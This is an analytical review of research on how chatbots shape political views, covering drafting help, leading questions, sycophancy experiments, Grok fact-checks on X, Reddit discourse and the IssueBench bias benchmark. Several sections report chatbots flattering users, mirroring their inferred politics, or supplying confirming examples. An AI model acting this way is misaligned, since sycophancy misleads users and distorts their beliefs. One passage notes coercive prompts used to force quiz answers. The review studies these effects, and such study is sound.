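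The two studies probably differ because of whether the chatbot was told what the writer thought. Röttger and colleagues always gave it the writer's position. Participants in the happiness study could ask for an essay without saying what they thought, and a chatbot that hasn't been given a side is likely to cover both. If so, dilution is mainly a risk for people who haven't told the chatbot where they stand, while the woman who asks for a speech against the bus lane is more likely to get one that is stronger than she meant. This doesn't explain the self-driving car essays, which already took a position. On political subjects, that kind of drift would depend on how one-sided the models' drafts are.

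### The case for one-sided help

A citizen who asks for a one-sided letter is doing nothing wrong. People have long relied on lawyers, speechwriters and union template letters, and nobody expects those to give the other side equal space. A representative who gets a letter about Measure C wants to know how the writer would like her to vote, which a balanced draft wouldn't tell her.

A chatbot that refused to help, or hedged every draft, would also do the most harm to people who struggle to put their case in writing, while a lobbying firm can write its own letters. In Röttger and colleagues' study, AI help raised perceived confidence by 18.3 points for the writers who had seemed least confident, and by only 2.6 points for those who already seemed confident. But only people who have access to a chatbot and know how to use it can benefit.

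Writers also preferred the AI paragraph to their own in 63% of cases, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. Most didn't like the idea of AI making them seem more extreme, but warning them that it tends to do so had no reliable effect on what they chose. Their choices are good evidence that they found the text useful, but don't show that it was faithful to their views. The AI paragraphs also persuaded other readers slightly more than the human ones did, so a distorted draft affects readers as well as the writer.

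Röttger and colleagues tried to make the drafts more faithful to writers' views. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's stance didn't work. Generating several drafts and choosing the one predicted to be closest to the writer's position cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but the share of cases in which writers preferred the AI text to their own fell from 59% to 49%. The chosen drafts also lost some of the confidence and clarity that writers had liked.

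A chatbot could write the letter the voter asked for and then tell him separately how his representative is likely to answer. This would show him the other side without weakening the letter. He may want to know the likely answer anyway, since a letter that deals with the obvious objection is usually better. The own-side conversations in Zhu and colleagues' experiment suggest that people can soften their views while hearing objections to a case they are still making, but nobody in these studies tested a drafting assistant that raises such objections.

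## Does it matter that users choose what to ask, and whether to ask at all?

People who only want information from a chatbot still make choices that researchers make for participants in a persuasion experiment. The voter with the reservoir bond could have read the county's leaflet or left that part of his ballot blank, but he decided to ask a chatbot. He also chose which company's chatbot to use, asked what a yes vote would do rather than who would end up paying, and worded the question neutrally. People query selectively when they make these choices in ways related to their views.

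| Choice | Why real effects could be smaller than in an experiment | Why they could be larger |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to ask | The people who are easiest to persuade may never ask | People may ask when they are unsure |
| Which chatbot | People may avoid chatbots they expect to disagree with them | People may trust a chatbot they picked themselves |
| What to ask | People may ask only about points that favour their side | People may ask about the points that will decide their vote |
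| How to word it | A leading question may bring back what the user already believes | One-sided facts may make the user's view more extreme |

The average effect in an experiment that assigns everyone the same conversation can't show how much the chatbot moves the people who would have chosen to have that conversation. Suppose a chatbot moves participants 8 points on average, and one in five of them would have asked it about the subject anyway. The average would be 8 if those people moved 16 points and everyone else moved 6, but also if they moved 2 points and everyone else moved 9.5. The effect on the people who would have asked is eight times as large in the first case.

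### Leading questions

Suppose two of the voter's neighbours also ask about the bond. One types "How would the reservoir bond protect us in a drought?" and the other "Why is the reservoir bond a waste of money?" A chatbot could answer both questions accurately and still leave the neighbours with opposite impressions, because each asked for only one side's reasons.

*The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) reports 21 studies of such questions, with almost 10,000 people. In one, 768 people rated their beliefs on topics such as nuclear energy and crime, then wrote the search term they would use to learn more. A research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis judged whether each term favoured one answer. The share that did ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic impact of coronavirus. The terms tended to lean towards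 what the writer already believed, but the correlations were weak, between 0.13 and 0.24.

To test whether the wording of a query affects beliefs, the researchers had 774 people read an answer from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5, now a very old model) to one of two opposite queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad". The answers acknowledged the other side, but the two groups' beliefs about nuclear energy, crime and gas prices still ended up about half a standard deviation apart. Similar experiments with Google produced a larger gap for nuclear energy and a smaller one for crime, so neither tool was clearly worse. When people saw identical Google results about caffeine under different search terms, their beliefs didn't differ, so the gaps come from what people read and not from hints in the search terms about what the researchers expected.

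The gap is half a standard deviation when everyone uses a leading query, but most people don't. Only 17% of the search terms for nuclear energy leaned either way. Even if all of those leaned towards the searcher's own belief, and a neutral query left people halfway between the two groups, wording would push supporters and opponents apart by less than a tenth of a standard deviation (17% of a half).

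A study in which people searched Google about caffeine in their own words also suggests that wording has a small effect. People who started out one point more favourable to caffeine than others finished 0.64 points more favourable after using their own search terms, and 0.55 points more favourable when everyone used the same balanced term. Most of the initial difference remained after a balanced search, so the wording of the question can explain only a little of why people's beliefs persist.

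Politics may be different. After the 2020 U.S. election, Google users in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump won" or "Trump win" than for "Biden won" or "Biden win". The correlation with the Republican vote share was 0.53, much higher than for any of the topics above, though state averages tend to correlate more strongly than data on individuals. People who word political questions in a more partisan way may also be harder to persuade with the answers. Leung and Urminsky expect broader search results to help less on polarized subjects, where people have more reason to dismiss what they don't like.

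Few people seem to write leading questions on purpose. In four of the studies, between 5% and 11% said they had chosen their words to confirm what they believed, and excluding these people didn't change the results. Others may have done the same but not wanted to admit it. But if most leading questions come from habit, someone who sincerely wants to understand the bond could get only one side without noticing. A second search didn't help in the one small study that tried it.

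### Are people more one-sided with chatbots than with search engines?

In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) compared a search engine with chatbots when AI search was still new. They asked 115 Americans to research universal health care, student debt or funding for sanctuary cities, which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement. Each person used an ordinary search engine, a chatbot based on GPT-4 that linked to its sources, or a version of the chatbot without links. All three drew on the same balanced set of 47 documents for each topic, and everyone had to make at least three queries.

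The researchers classified each query as favouring the person's existing view, going against it or neutral. The share favouring it was 1.5 percentage points higher than the share going against it with the search engine, and 15 and 16 points higher with the two chatbots. People made about three and a half queries each, so the chatbot gap amounts to roughly one extra question favouring the person's view for every two people. This may be because a few search keywords, such as "sanctuary cities funding", don't favour either side, while a full sentence leaves more room for an opinion.

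The extra one-sided questions had no detectable effect on people's opinions or on the essays they wrote afterwards, perhaps because the chatbots gave balanced answers whatever people asked. However, the chatbot groups later showed a stronger preference than the search group for a new article that agreed with them over one that didn't. On a five-point scale of agreement, the two articles' ratings differed by about 1.8 points in the chatbot groups and 0.8 in the search group. Nobody had rated articles before the search, and each chatbot group had fewer than 40 people, so some of the difference between the groups may have existed from the start.

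In a second experiment with 213 people, some used a chatbot that expressed an opinion. When it reinforced their views, they asked even more one-sided questions. This suggests a loop in which a leading question gets an agreeable answer, which encourages another leading question. An experiment that supplies the question can't detect this loop because it depends on people choosing what to ask next.

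Chatbots have changed a great deal since then, but a newer study shows that the risk remains. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had people try to work out a hidden number rule with a chatbot. An ordinary GPT model behaved much like one told to supply confirming examples. The 105 people who used the ordinary model became 5.4 points more confident on average over three rounds. The comparison group got random sequences that fitted the true rule, including ones that people's guesses didn't predict. A number puzzle is very different from a ballot measure, which people can also hear about from newspapers and relatives, but the mechanism could be the same. If a user's message contains a guess, a helpful chatbot may look for examples that fit it.

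Neutral wording may not prevent this. Researchers at Penn State found that models mirrored users' politics more when they could accurately infer those politics from the conversation. *AI Pandering*, by Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2026), reported similar behaviour with simulated users who never stated their ideology. Someone who has spent an hour complaining to a chatbot about taxes might therefore get a different answer about the bond than a new user who types the same question.

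A chatbot can also correct for a leading question. Leung and Urminsky noticed that an AI version of Microsoft's Bing sometimes changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons" before searching. In their last study, 793 people wrote their own questions about age and mental ability. Half got an answer from a chatbot told to cover several perspectives, and the rest got a narrower answer. The broader answers left people with a more positive view of ageing, by 0.6 points, and people found them just as useful and relevant. The study compared group averages, so we can't tell whether people who began with opposite beliefs ended up closer together. But the result suggests a company could reduce the effect of wording without annoying its users.

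### Do people ask for advice where it would harden their views?

Even if wording has a small effect, people might use chatbots mainly for subjects where the answers push them further the way they already lean. Conlon and Schwardmann tested for this in their experiment, in which a sycophantic chatbot brought people's decisions closer together.

Participants read about a decision, said which way they were leaning, and then said whether they would rather talk to the chatbot about this decision or save the conversation for a later one. For 1% of participants, one of these choices was carried out, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly. In nearly all cases, though, software randomly assigned the participant to talk to the ordinary chatbot, talk to a more sycophantic one, or go straight to the decision. The researchers could therefore measure the chatbot's effect both on decisions people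 had wanted to discuss and on those they hadn't.

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between people leaning opposite ways by 0.20 standard deviations, whether or not they had wanted to discuss the decision. When the researchers combined the results for both chatbots, the gap narrowed by 0.16 standard deviations on decisions people had wanted to discuss and by 0.10 on the others. They take this as a sign that people, if anything, choose the conversations that moderate them more. The difference could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to say that they found no selection in either direction.

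People mostly wanted help with decisions that were complicated or had a correct answer, and were less keen to discuss moral ones. That fits with caring more about making the right decision than about having their views confirmed. People who used AI at least weekly moderated their decisions by 0.26 standard deviations, compared with 0.10 for those who used it less often, so frequent users did not seem especially easy to flatter into a more extreme choice.

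The chatbot mostly agreed with people but still moderated them, possibly because about 38% of the considerations it raised didn't support the user's leaning. People have probably already thought of their own side's reasons, so these other considerations are more likely to be new to them. The chatbot also reduced errors by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer, so it gave people some useful information. The more sycophantic version left the gap about the same, and the share of considerations that didn't support the user's leaning fell to 23%.

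The headline figure of 0.22 standard deviations probably overstates how much people's thinking converged. Three of the 30 tasks offered only two options. On those tasks, someone who leans towards yes and would have chosen it can switch only to no, so even random changes of mind look like convergence. When the researchers used people's certainty instead of their choice on those three tasks, the convergence fell to 0.13 standard deviations but was still statistically significant.

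### From economic decisions to politics

The tasks came from an earlier study of economic behaviour, and few of them resemble a political argument. In one, people said how strongly they would support a policy that raised household incomes by $5,000 and caused 10% inflation. In another, they decided how much of a contest winner's prize to give to the loser. Neither task involves a political party, and people's friends seem unlikely to think less of them for their answers. Conlon and Schwardmann acknowledge that sycophancy may have stronger effects on topics tied to people's identities.

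The experiment also removed most of the choice about wording. The software supplied an opening message that described the decision and stated the person's leaning, and only 14% of conversations began with an edited version. In Zu's political conversations, most users revealed no position. Stating everyone's leaning made it easier than usual for the chatbot to flatter people, but the supplied message also replaced leading questions they might have written themselves. It's hard to know which effect matters more.

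Participants could choose whether to talk to the chatbot now or later, but they couldn't decline altogether, because the researchers wanted to hold the number of conversations constant. People who would never consult a chatbot about politics therefore had conversations too. The test rules out a strong tendency to pick the wrong tasks, but it can't show how people who seek out a political conversation differ from those who don't.

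Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied polarized topics in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first of three experiments, 1,083 Americans had a brief conversation with GPT-4o about either gun control or cats and dogs. The researchers told one version of the chatbot to affirm the person's view and another to question it, and they gave a third no instructions. The later experiments added abortion, immigration and health care, and newer models.

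*What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that the affirming chatbot made people's attitudes 2.7 points more extreme and 4.0 points more certain, while the questioning one made them 2.3 points less extreme. The chatbot without instructions had no significant effect on extremity, although the researchers had expected one.

This null result is the closest evidence here to default behaviour on a divisive subject, and it only partly supports Conlon and Schwardmann. An ordinary chatbot didn't make people more extreme in either study, but the moderation seen in economic decisions didn't clearly extend to politics. People with firm views on gun control may hear little new in a short conversation about it. They also had to discuss the subject, so the experiment doesn't show what they would have asked in a chat they started themselves.

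The third experiment by Rathje and colleagues tested the effects of facts and validation separately. An affirming chatbot that supplied facts left people with more extreme views than a questioning one that supplied facts. When neither supplied facts, there was no such difference. Validation mostly affected how much people enjoyed the chat. This matters for leading questions because a person who asks only for reasons a bond measure is a waste of money will get one-sided facts even from a chatbot that offers no validation.

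### Choosing a chatbot

Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred affirming chatbots and chose them over disagreeable ones. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people slightly disliked the more sycophantic version. They found it less useful and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. These findings are compatible because Rathje and colleagues compared agreement with contradiction, while Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary agreement with more of it. People may want about as much agreement as they get now and mainly avoid chatbots that argue with them. If so, few people would choose the chatbot tested in the second experiment of *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which always took the opposite side.

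People also saw the affirming chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased. Someone looking for a neutral chatbot could therefore end up with one that agrees with him.

Suspicion of bias makes a chatbot less persuasive even when people do talk to it. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had three rounds of conversation with GPT-4.1, which the researchers had told to argue truthfully for the economists' view. Some first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources from the party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

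Without a warning, agreement with the rejected belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning, it fell by 0.86 points, so the warning reduced persuasion by 28% (plausible range 16% to 40%). The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34% to 22%. People who read that warning wrote more and argued back more, so they hadn't just stopped paying attention.

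The warning reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by only 28%, which suggests that distrust alone may not protect people. But everyone in this study had to talk to ChatGPT, and the warning also made people less willing to let AI challenge their political and economic opinions again. Outside an experiment, some of them might have left the chat, so the overall loss of influence could be much larger than 28%. The users who stayed would be less suspicious, so the effect per conversation might even rise.

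There are early signs that politics affects which chatbot people use. Burn-Murdoch's simulation allowed for Democrats and Republicans favouring different chatbots. DiGiuseppe and Robison found that, among participants who saw no warning, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their side. They also mention QuitGPT, a campaign among left-wing organizers over political donations by AI companies and their executives. None of this measures how far users have sorted themselves by party, and most people in DiGiuseppe and Robison's control group didn't yet have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics.

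If sorting does grow, two people could ask the same neutral question and get different answers without either chatbot adapting to its user. A Republican who asks Grok and a Democrat who asks ChatGPT would each get an answer from a model closer to their own side. A persuasion experiment that assigns chatbots at random deliberately removes the link between people's politics and the chatbot they use. That is the right way to compare models, but it exposes people to chatbots they might have avoided.

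### Are the people who ask easier to persuade?

There is a good case that people who choose to ask chatbots about politics are especially open to persuasion. People have most reason to ask when they don't know the answer, and those who haven't formed an opinion are easier to persuade. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), several voters said they relied on chatbots for minor races that get little news coverage, which fits what Anthropic found during the midterms. If most real conversations are about such subjects, where opinions are often easier to change, an experiment on Trump and Harris will underestimate how much those conversations influence people.

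The opposite argument starts with people who are already interested in politics, who have more questions but also firmer views. In the Change Research poll, undecided voters were less likely than voters overall to say they would use a chatbot to learn about candidates. A partisan who asks only for her own side's arguments may hear nothing that could move her towards the other side. If her views change at all, they will probably become firmer.

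Both arguments may be right, but about different subjects. A person can have a fixed view on abortion and no idea whom to support for county judge. The poll also asked about candidates in general, so undecided voters might still turn to a chatbot when they reach an unfamiliar line on the ballot. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the same correction for selective querying to every experiment.

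NPR's main example fits neither case neatly. Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He told it that he usually votes Republican, but not for candidates from the Make America Great Again movement. He himself then raised immigration, an issue on which he leans left. Someone looking only for reasons to vote Republican would have had little cause to bring that up.

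Johnson chose the criteria and asked ChatGPT to compare the candidates against them. If it described a candidate's record inaccurately, he could vote for the wrong person without changing his mind about any issue. A test that measured his opinion on immigration before and after the conversation would find no effect, even though the chatbot had changed his vote.

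## What happens when people share what a chatbot told them?

Suppose the voter with the reservoir bond pastes the chatbot's explanation into a group chat with 40 neighbours. A persuasion test would have ended with his second questionnaire, so it could detect only the change in his own opinion. If the explanation moved him 4 points and each neighbour a quarter of a point, the neighbours' combined shift would be 10 points, more than twice his.

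The neighbours also see only what he passes on. He might ask the chatbot five questions and paste only the two answers that make the bond look bad. The neighbours would then get a one-sided picture even if the chatbot had given him a balanced one. Studying the chatbot's answers won't reveal this selective sharing, because the slant comes from which answers he chooses to share.

People can share a chatbot conversation through a link or a screenshot after reading the answer, and a screenshot lets them crop out parts that don't suit them. They can also post something a chatbot helped them write, usually without telling readers. On X, they can ask Grok a question publicly by tagging it in a reply. Grok's answer appears underneath for anyone to read, so they agree to publish it before they know what it will be.

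### Conversations people made public

*ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected conversations that users of ChatGPT, Grok and three other chatbots had made public. Zu compared this dataset with WildChat, whose users hadn't chosen particular conversations to share.

| | ShareChat | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that were political | 18.7% | 3.3% |
| Political conversations in which the user took a position | 27.8% | 8.2% |
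| All conversations in which the user took a political position | About 5.2% | About 0.3% |

The last row multiplies the first two. Opinion and argument also made up 25.0% of ShareChat's political messages, compared with 9.4% across all three of Zu's datasets. After adjusting for topic, language, conversation length and type of model, Zu found that ShareChat's political conversations were still 11.8 percentage points more likely to include expressive use, such as arguing a point, than WildChat's. The adjusted gap for taking a position was 16.9 points.

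These gaps don't show how much sharing matters, because the datasets differ in other ways. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which also uses both datasets, warns that comparisons between them mix differences in how the conversations were collected, where users lived and which versions of the models they used. Adjusting for the model doesn't remove the differences between Grok subscribers and people who visited a free research site.

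Even among similar users, shared conversations could be more opinionated than unshared ones for two reasons. People may choose their most opinionated conversations to share, or they may write more opinionated messages when they plan to show them to someone. A chatbot company could distinguish between these explanations by comparing the same person's shared and unshared conversations and checking whether the person decided to share before or after writing the messages.

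Zu's models classified only users' messages, so the gaps also can't show why people shared a conversation. A man who publishes his argument with a chatbot about immigration may be pleased that it agreed with him, or he may want to show his friends how biased it is.

### Asking Grok in front of everyone

*@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) covers 1.67 million English-language requests for Grok or Perplexity's chatbot to fact-check posts on X, made between February and September 2025. These requests made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two chatbots. People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the reverse was true of Perplexity. This is stronger evidence that people choose chatbots along party lines than the early signs in the previous section. Supporters of both parties were more likely to question posts by Republicans than posts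 by Democrats, and both chatbots were more likely to rate Republicans' posts inaccurate.

*Grok in the Wild* (Mei, Wolfe and colleagues, 2026) studied 41,735 English-language exchanges from August to November 2025 and found that in 18.9% of them the user wanted support for an argument. One user had Grok explain the saying "birds of a feather flock together", then asked how it applied to people named in Jeffrey Epstein's birthday book. Others quoted an old Grok post instead of asking again. Because they already knew what the post said, they could share only posts that suited them, but the study doesn't count how often this happened.

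Someone who asks a new question has less control. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, analysed requests to Grok from January and February 2026 containing phrases such as "is this true". Among posts that Grok judged either true or false, it called 51.4% true. If the people asking doubted those posts, Grok publicly contradicted them about half the time. But some may have believed the post and wanted support, and the researchers' model classified about a quarter of the requests as rhetorical or as containing no question.

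It's hard to say how accurate the answers are, because professional fact-checkers often disagree. In a sample of 100 posts, Renault and colleagues found that Grok's public replies matched a human fact-checker's rating 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. A later version of the study, which Wack and Warren cite, has 188 posts and a smaller gap, with 57.9% agreement for Grok-3 and 59.3% among the fact-checkers. Grok therefore agreed with the fact-checkers almost as often as they agreed with each other. However, the two chatbots gave opposite verdicts on 13.6% of the posts that both rated, so the answer sometimes depends on which chatbot a person asks.

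Most of Grok's replies reach very few people. *Asking Grok* (Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2026) found that the typical reply in a random sample from spring 2025 was displayed 44 times and received no likes. Mei and colleagues found that half of Grok's replies had 20 views or fewer after two days, while the posts that started the threads had a median of 39,304 views. People typically tagged Grok almost eight hours after the original post, when most readers had presumably moved on.

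The average reply in that study had 147 views, though, so a few replies reached far more people than most. People can also repeat an answer outside the thread. In July 2025, Grok wrongly identified a photograph of a girl seeking food in Gaza as one of a Yazidi girl in Syria in 2014. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, users repeated the claim and called for the real photograph to be flagged as misinformation. View counts for Grok's replies don't include people who saw the claim only in users' posts.

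Readers seem to accept what chatbots tell them. In a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans, Renault and colleagues found that chatbot fact-checks improved the accuracy of people's beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks did in other studies. Participants' responses split along party lines when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, but not when they knew it came from Perplexity. Readers on X always know which chatbot they are reading, so the same split may occur there.

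People may also accept wrong answers. In *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent and Incongruent Large Language Models* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026), 705 people questioned left-leaning or right-leaning chatbots about political headlines. The answers changed how much people trusted the headlines, even when the chatbot's politics opposed their own, or when it was wrong or reached no conclusion. Because participants had to ask the chatbot themselves, they were more like people who tag Grok than people who see its reply while scrolling.

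### Reddit before and after ChatGPT

When people post text that a chatbot helped write, readers usually can't tell, and neither can researchers. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, looked instead for a change across a whole forum after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used 6.9 million posts and comments from r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, and compared the change between autumn and winter that year with the change a year earlier:

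estimated effect = (winter 2022–23 − autumn 2022) − (winter 2021–22 − autumn 2021)

The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) by counting phrases that one party uses more in Congress, such as "gun violence" for Democrats and "illegal immigrants" for Republicans. After the release, comments by liberal-leaning commenters moved 0.003 to the left and those by conservative-leaning commenters moved about 0.003 to the right. The researchers calculate that this is enough to move a typical comment into the most extreme 30% on its side, which is possible only because most comments score very close to zero. Comments also became slightly less hostile and less toxic.

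The midterm elections, held three weeks before ChatGPT's release, might also explain the polarization. Wang and colleagues reran the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out three weeks, six months or a year earlier and found no similar polarization. This is evidence against the midterms as the cause, but it doesn't rule out events after the release, such as a congressional committee's referral of Donald Trump for prosecution that December.

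A bigger problem is that the researchers classified commenters as liberal or conservative using their comments from June to November 2021, a period that includes the whole first autumn in the comparison. Some commenters will have been labelled liberal partly because they happened to use liberal phrases that autumn, and their scores would drift back towards the centre that winter even if their politics stayed the same. Suppose the average for liberal commenters rose from −0.010 to −0.007 in the first year for this reason, and stayed at −0.007 throughout the second. The formula would give 0 − 0.003 = −0.003, which looks like a move to the left after ChatGPT's release.

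The same drift would make conservatives appear to move right. It would be strongest among people who comment rarely, since a few unusual comments can decide their label. The reported polarization was concentrated in that group. Wang and colleagues think those users polarized more because they relied more on ChatGPT. That may be true, but the sorting could produce the same pattern without any chatbot. The sorting doesn't explain the fall in hostility, because the researchers didn't sort users by tone.

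They also found that comments written with a chatbot's help tended to echo the politics of whatever they replied to, and interpreted this as sycophancy. They counted a comment as chatbot-assisted if it was among the 30% that a 2019 OpenAI detector rated least likely to be human. But the detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% chance of being human, although nine of the twelve months in the sample came before ChatGPT existed. It evidently misclassifies a lot of human writing as machine-written, so the echoing may have little to do with chatbots.

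### What assisted comments do to a group

An experiment avoids the detection problem because the researchers decide who gets AI help. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 Americans into online groups of five to discuss cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income for ten minutes each. Some groups had no AI, and each of the others had one of four tools: a chatbot, suggested replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

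All four tools made comments longer, and the chatbot raised the average from 19 words to 29. People with the chatbot or the suggested replies said that AI would make them more likely to join online discussions. But dislikes increased with every tool, and people found the comments less informative and lower in quality when the group had the chatbot or the conversation starters. Møller and colleagues report that conversation got worse after AI-assisted comments appeared in a thread, even among people who weren't using the tool.

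AI paragraphs persuaded Röttger and colleagues' readers slightly more than human ones did, but those readers didn't know AI was involved. People in these groups, however, often suspected each other of using it. In groups with an AI tool, participants thought around 40% of the others were using AI, compared with 14% in groups without one. The group experiment focused on participation and discussion quality, so a comment that readers disliked may still have changed their minds about basic income.

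The suggested replies offer another possible reason for the echoing on Reddit. People could choose a reply that agreed with the comment they were answering, disagreed with it or stayed neutral. In the discussion of basic income, 51% of the replies they chose agreed with the comment. If people use chatbots mainly to agree politely with each other, assisted comments will echo the posts they answer even when the chatbot has no bias towards agreement.

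### Do people share the answers that suit them?

None of these studies measured whether people share chatbot answers that support their views more often than answers that don't. They probably do, but nobody has estimated how large the difference is.

A study could ask people for their views, let them use a chatbot, and record which answers they shared with others. Raters who didn't know a user's views would judge which side each answer favoured. The table shows a hypothetical result of such a study.

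| | Answers received | Answers shared | Sharing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the user's view | 500 | 30 | 6% |
| Goes against it | 500 | 10 | 2% |

The chatbot was balanced in this example, but three-quarters of the answers other people saw supported the sharer's view. People might also share welcome answers because they are clearer or funnier than unwelcome ones. To rule that out, researchers could prepare two accurate answers of similar quality to the same question, each stressing a different side's points, and randomly choose which one each user gets. They could then show the shared answers to one group of new readers and a random selection of all the answers to another, and compare the two groups' opinions afterwards.

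Researchers could run an easier first test on X by saving Grok's replies straight away and checking whether requests disappear more often when the reply goes against the person who asked. When Mei and colleagues went back for Grok's replies after 48 hours, about 15% were missing, and in most of the cases they spot-checked, the user's request was gone too. Some of those users may have deleted their question because they disliked the answer.

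Either study would have to record what people wrote alongside the answers they shared. Someone might post a screenshot of a chatbot contradicting him, with a caption calling it biased. He has shared an unwelcome answer, but his friends may become more convinced of his view.

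## Can test questions be drawn from real conversations?

Researchers can study what chatbots tell people about politics without recruiting anyone, by sending a model political questions and scoring which side each answer favours. This method can't show whether the answers would change anyone's mind, but it lets researchers test thousands of questions cheaply, and they can take those questions from usage logs instead of inventing them.

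### Quizzes written for people

Early studies mostly gave models quizzes and surveys. A popular choice was the Political Compass Test, a website where people agree or disagree with 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". Each statement has four possible answers, none of them neutral. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found 12 studies that had used the test on language models. Ten of them used prompts meant to force the model to pick one of the four answers.

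When not pressured to choose, three of the four GPT models tested never picked an option. They usually replied that an AI has no personal opinions, and often gave arguments for both sides. Pressure made some models choose but not others. GPT-4 almost never picked an option, even when told that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die.

The forced answers also depended on small changes in wording. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a statement, its overall result moved by more than the distance between Joe Biden's and Donald Trump's results on the same test. They also had the model argue a clear position in a format such as a blog post. On 19 of the 62 statements, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the quiz but mostly disagreed in the longer text. It never switched the other way, so the quiz format may have encouraged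 agreement.

Those models are old, but newer ones have a milder version of the problem. Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, reworded the instructions for a set of survey questions and compared the answers. Agreement averaged about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. They call the models' positions "essentially invariant" to the wording, which seems too strong. If support and opposition were equally common, 0.7 would mean that about 15% of answers changed. The average also leaves out ten of the 43 models, which took a position on fewer than half the questions under at least one wording.

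### Turning real requests into templates

Paul Röttger, who led the Political Compass study and the one on AI-written opinion paragraphs described earlier, then helped build *IssueBench* (Röttger, Hinck and colleagues, 2026), a test based on real requests. The team started with 1.77 million opening messages from five datasets, including WildChat and LMSYS-Chat. They removed non-English messages and obviously irrelevant ones, such as coding requests, and used GPT-4 to find about 32,000 that concerned political issues. They used software to group similar messages, then reviewed the groups by hand to arrive at 212 issues. They worded each issue in neutral, positive and negative versions, such as "capitalism", "capitalism being good" and "capitalism being bad".

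GPT-4 also picked out about 8,700 political messages that asked for help with writing. Four graduate students turned these into 3,916 different templates by replacing the issue with a blank and removing any slant, but they kept the original spelling. For example, a request for "a positive poeem about trump getting indicted" became a request for "a poeem" about whatever issue filled the blank. Combining every template with three versions of each of the 212 issues gives 2,490,576 prompts.

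The researchers tested ten models with 1,000 of the templates. The larger of the two Llama 3.1 models also scored every reply, including its own, on a five-point scale from entirely favourable to entirely unfavourable. Even when the prompt was neutral, every model was consistent on more than 70% of the issues, meaning that at least half of its replies on each of those issues received the same score. GPT-4o-mini was consistent on 180 issues, staying neutral on 69 and taking a side on 111.

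Some of these leanings are what most people would want, such as writing negatively about racism and domestic violence. But GPT-4o-mini also wrote favourably about gender-inclusive language and cutting carbon emissions, which divide Americans. On 20 issues, the team could compare the models' leanings with the views of American visitors to iSideWith, a political quiz site. The models were closer to Democratic voters than to Republican ones on 17 of them. These voters chose to take an online quiz, and 20 issues cover a small part of American politics, so the result is better evidence of the lean's direction than of its size.

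The models usually wrote for whichever side the prompt named. GPT-4o-mini's texts were consistently favourable on 167 of the 212 positive versions and consistently unfavourable on 197 of the negative ones. They often included a brief point for the other side. The voter who wants a letter opposing the reservoir bond would probably get one, perhaps with a sentence acknowledging the risk of drought.

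IssueBench is much closer to real use than a quiz, but few of its prompts are ones that anyone typed. More than half of the templates needed edits beyond filling in a blank, often because the original request took a side. Using the same templates for every issue makes the issues comparable but produces some odd combinations, such as a request for a spy film about reducing carbon emissions. The names of some issues also favour one side. It's hard to imagine an essay against "helping the homeless", for example, which was among the issues GPT-4o-mini wrote about most positively.

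### Questions as well as essays

In a sample of political messages that the IssueBench team checked by hand, only 22.6% were writing requests. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (Chalkidis, 2026) extended IssueBench's method to people seeking information and people sharing or asking for opinions. It covers six topics: immigration, climate change, AI adoption, and the conflicts in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran. For each topic, Chalkidis made 450 prompts from templates and had Claude Opus 4.8 write another 450, using real messages as examples. A third of each set was neutral, and the rest favoured one side or the other. Three models scored GPT-5.4 mini's replies from −2 for one side to +2 for the other. Grok 4.3 gave similar results.

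Writing requests produced the most one-sided replies. When a Claude-written prompt favoured immigration, essays and similar texts leaned 1.82 points that way, compared with 0.78 for answers to information requests and 0.92 for replies about opinions. Chalkidis attributes this to compliance, since the chatbot is writing the one-sided text the user asked for. A score for slanted writing requests is therefore weak evidence of default behaviour. But compliance can't explain the leanings IssueBench found under neutral prompts, because those prompts didn't ask for a side.

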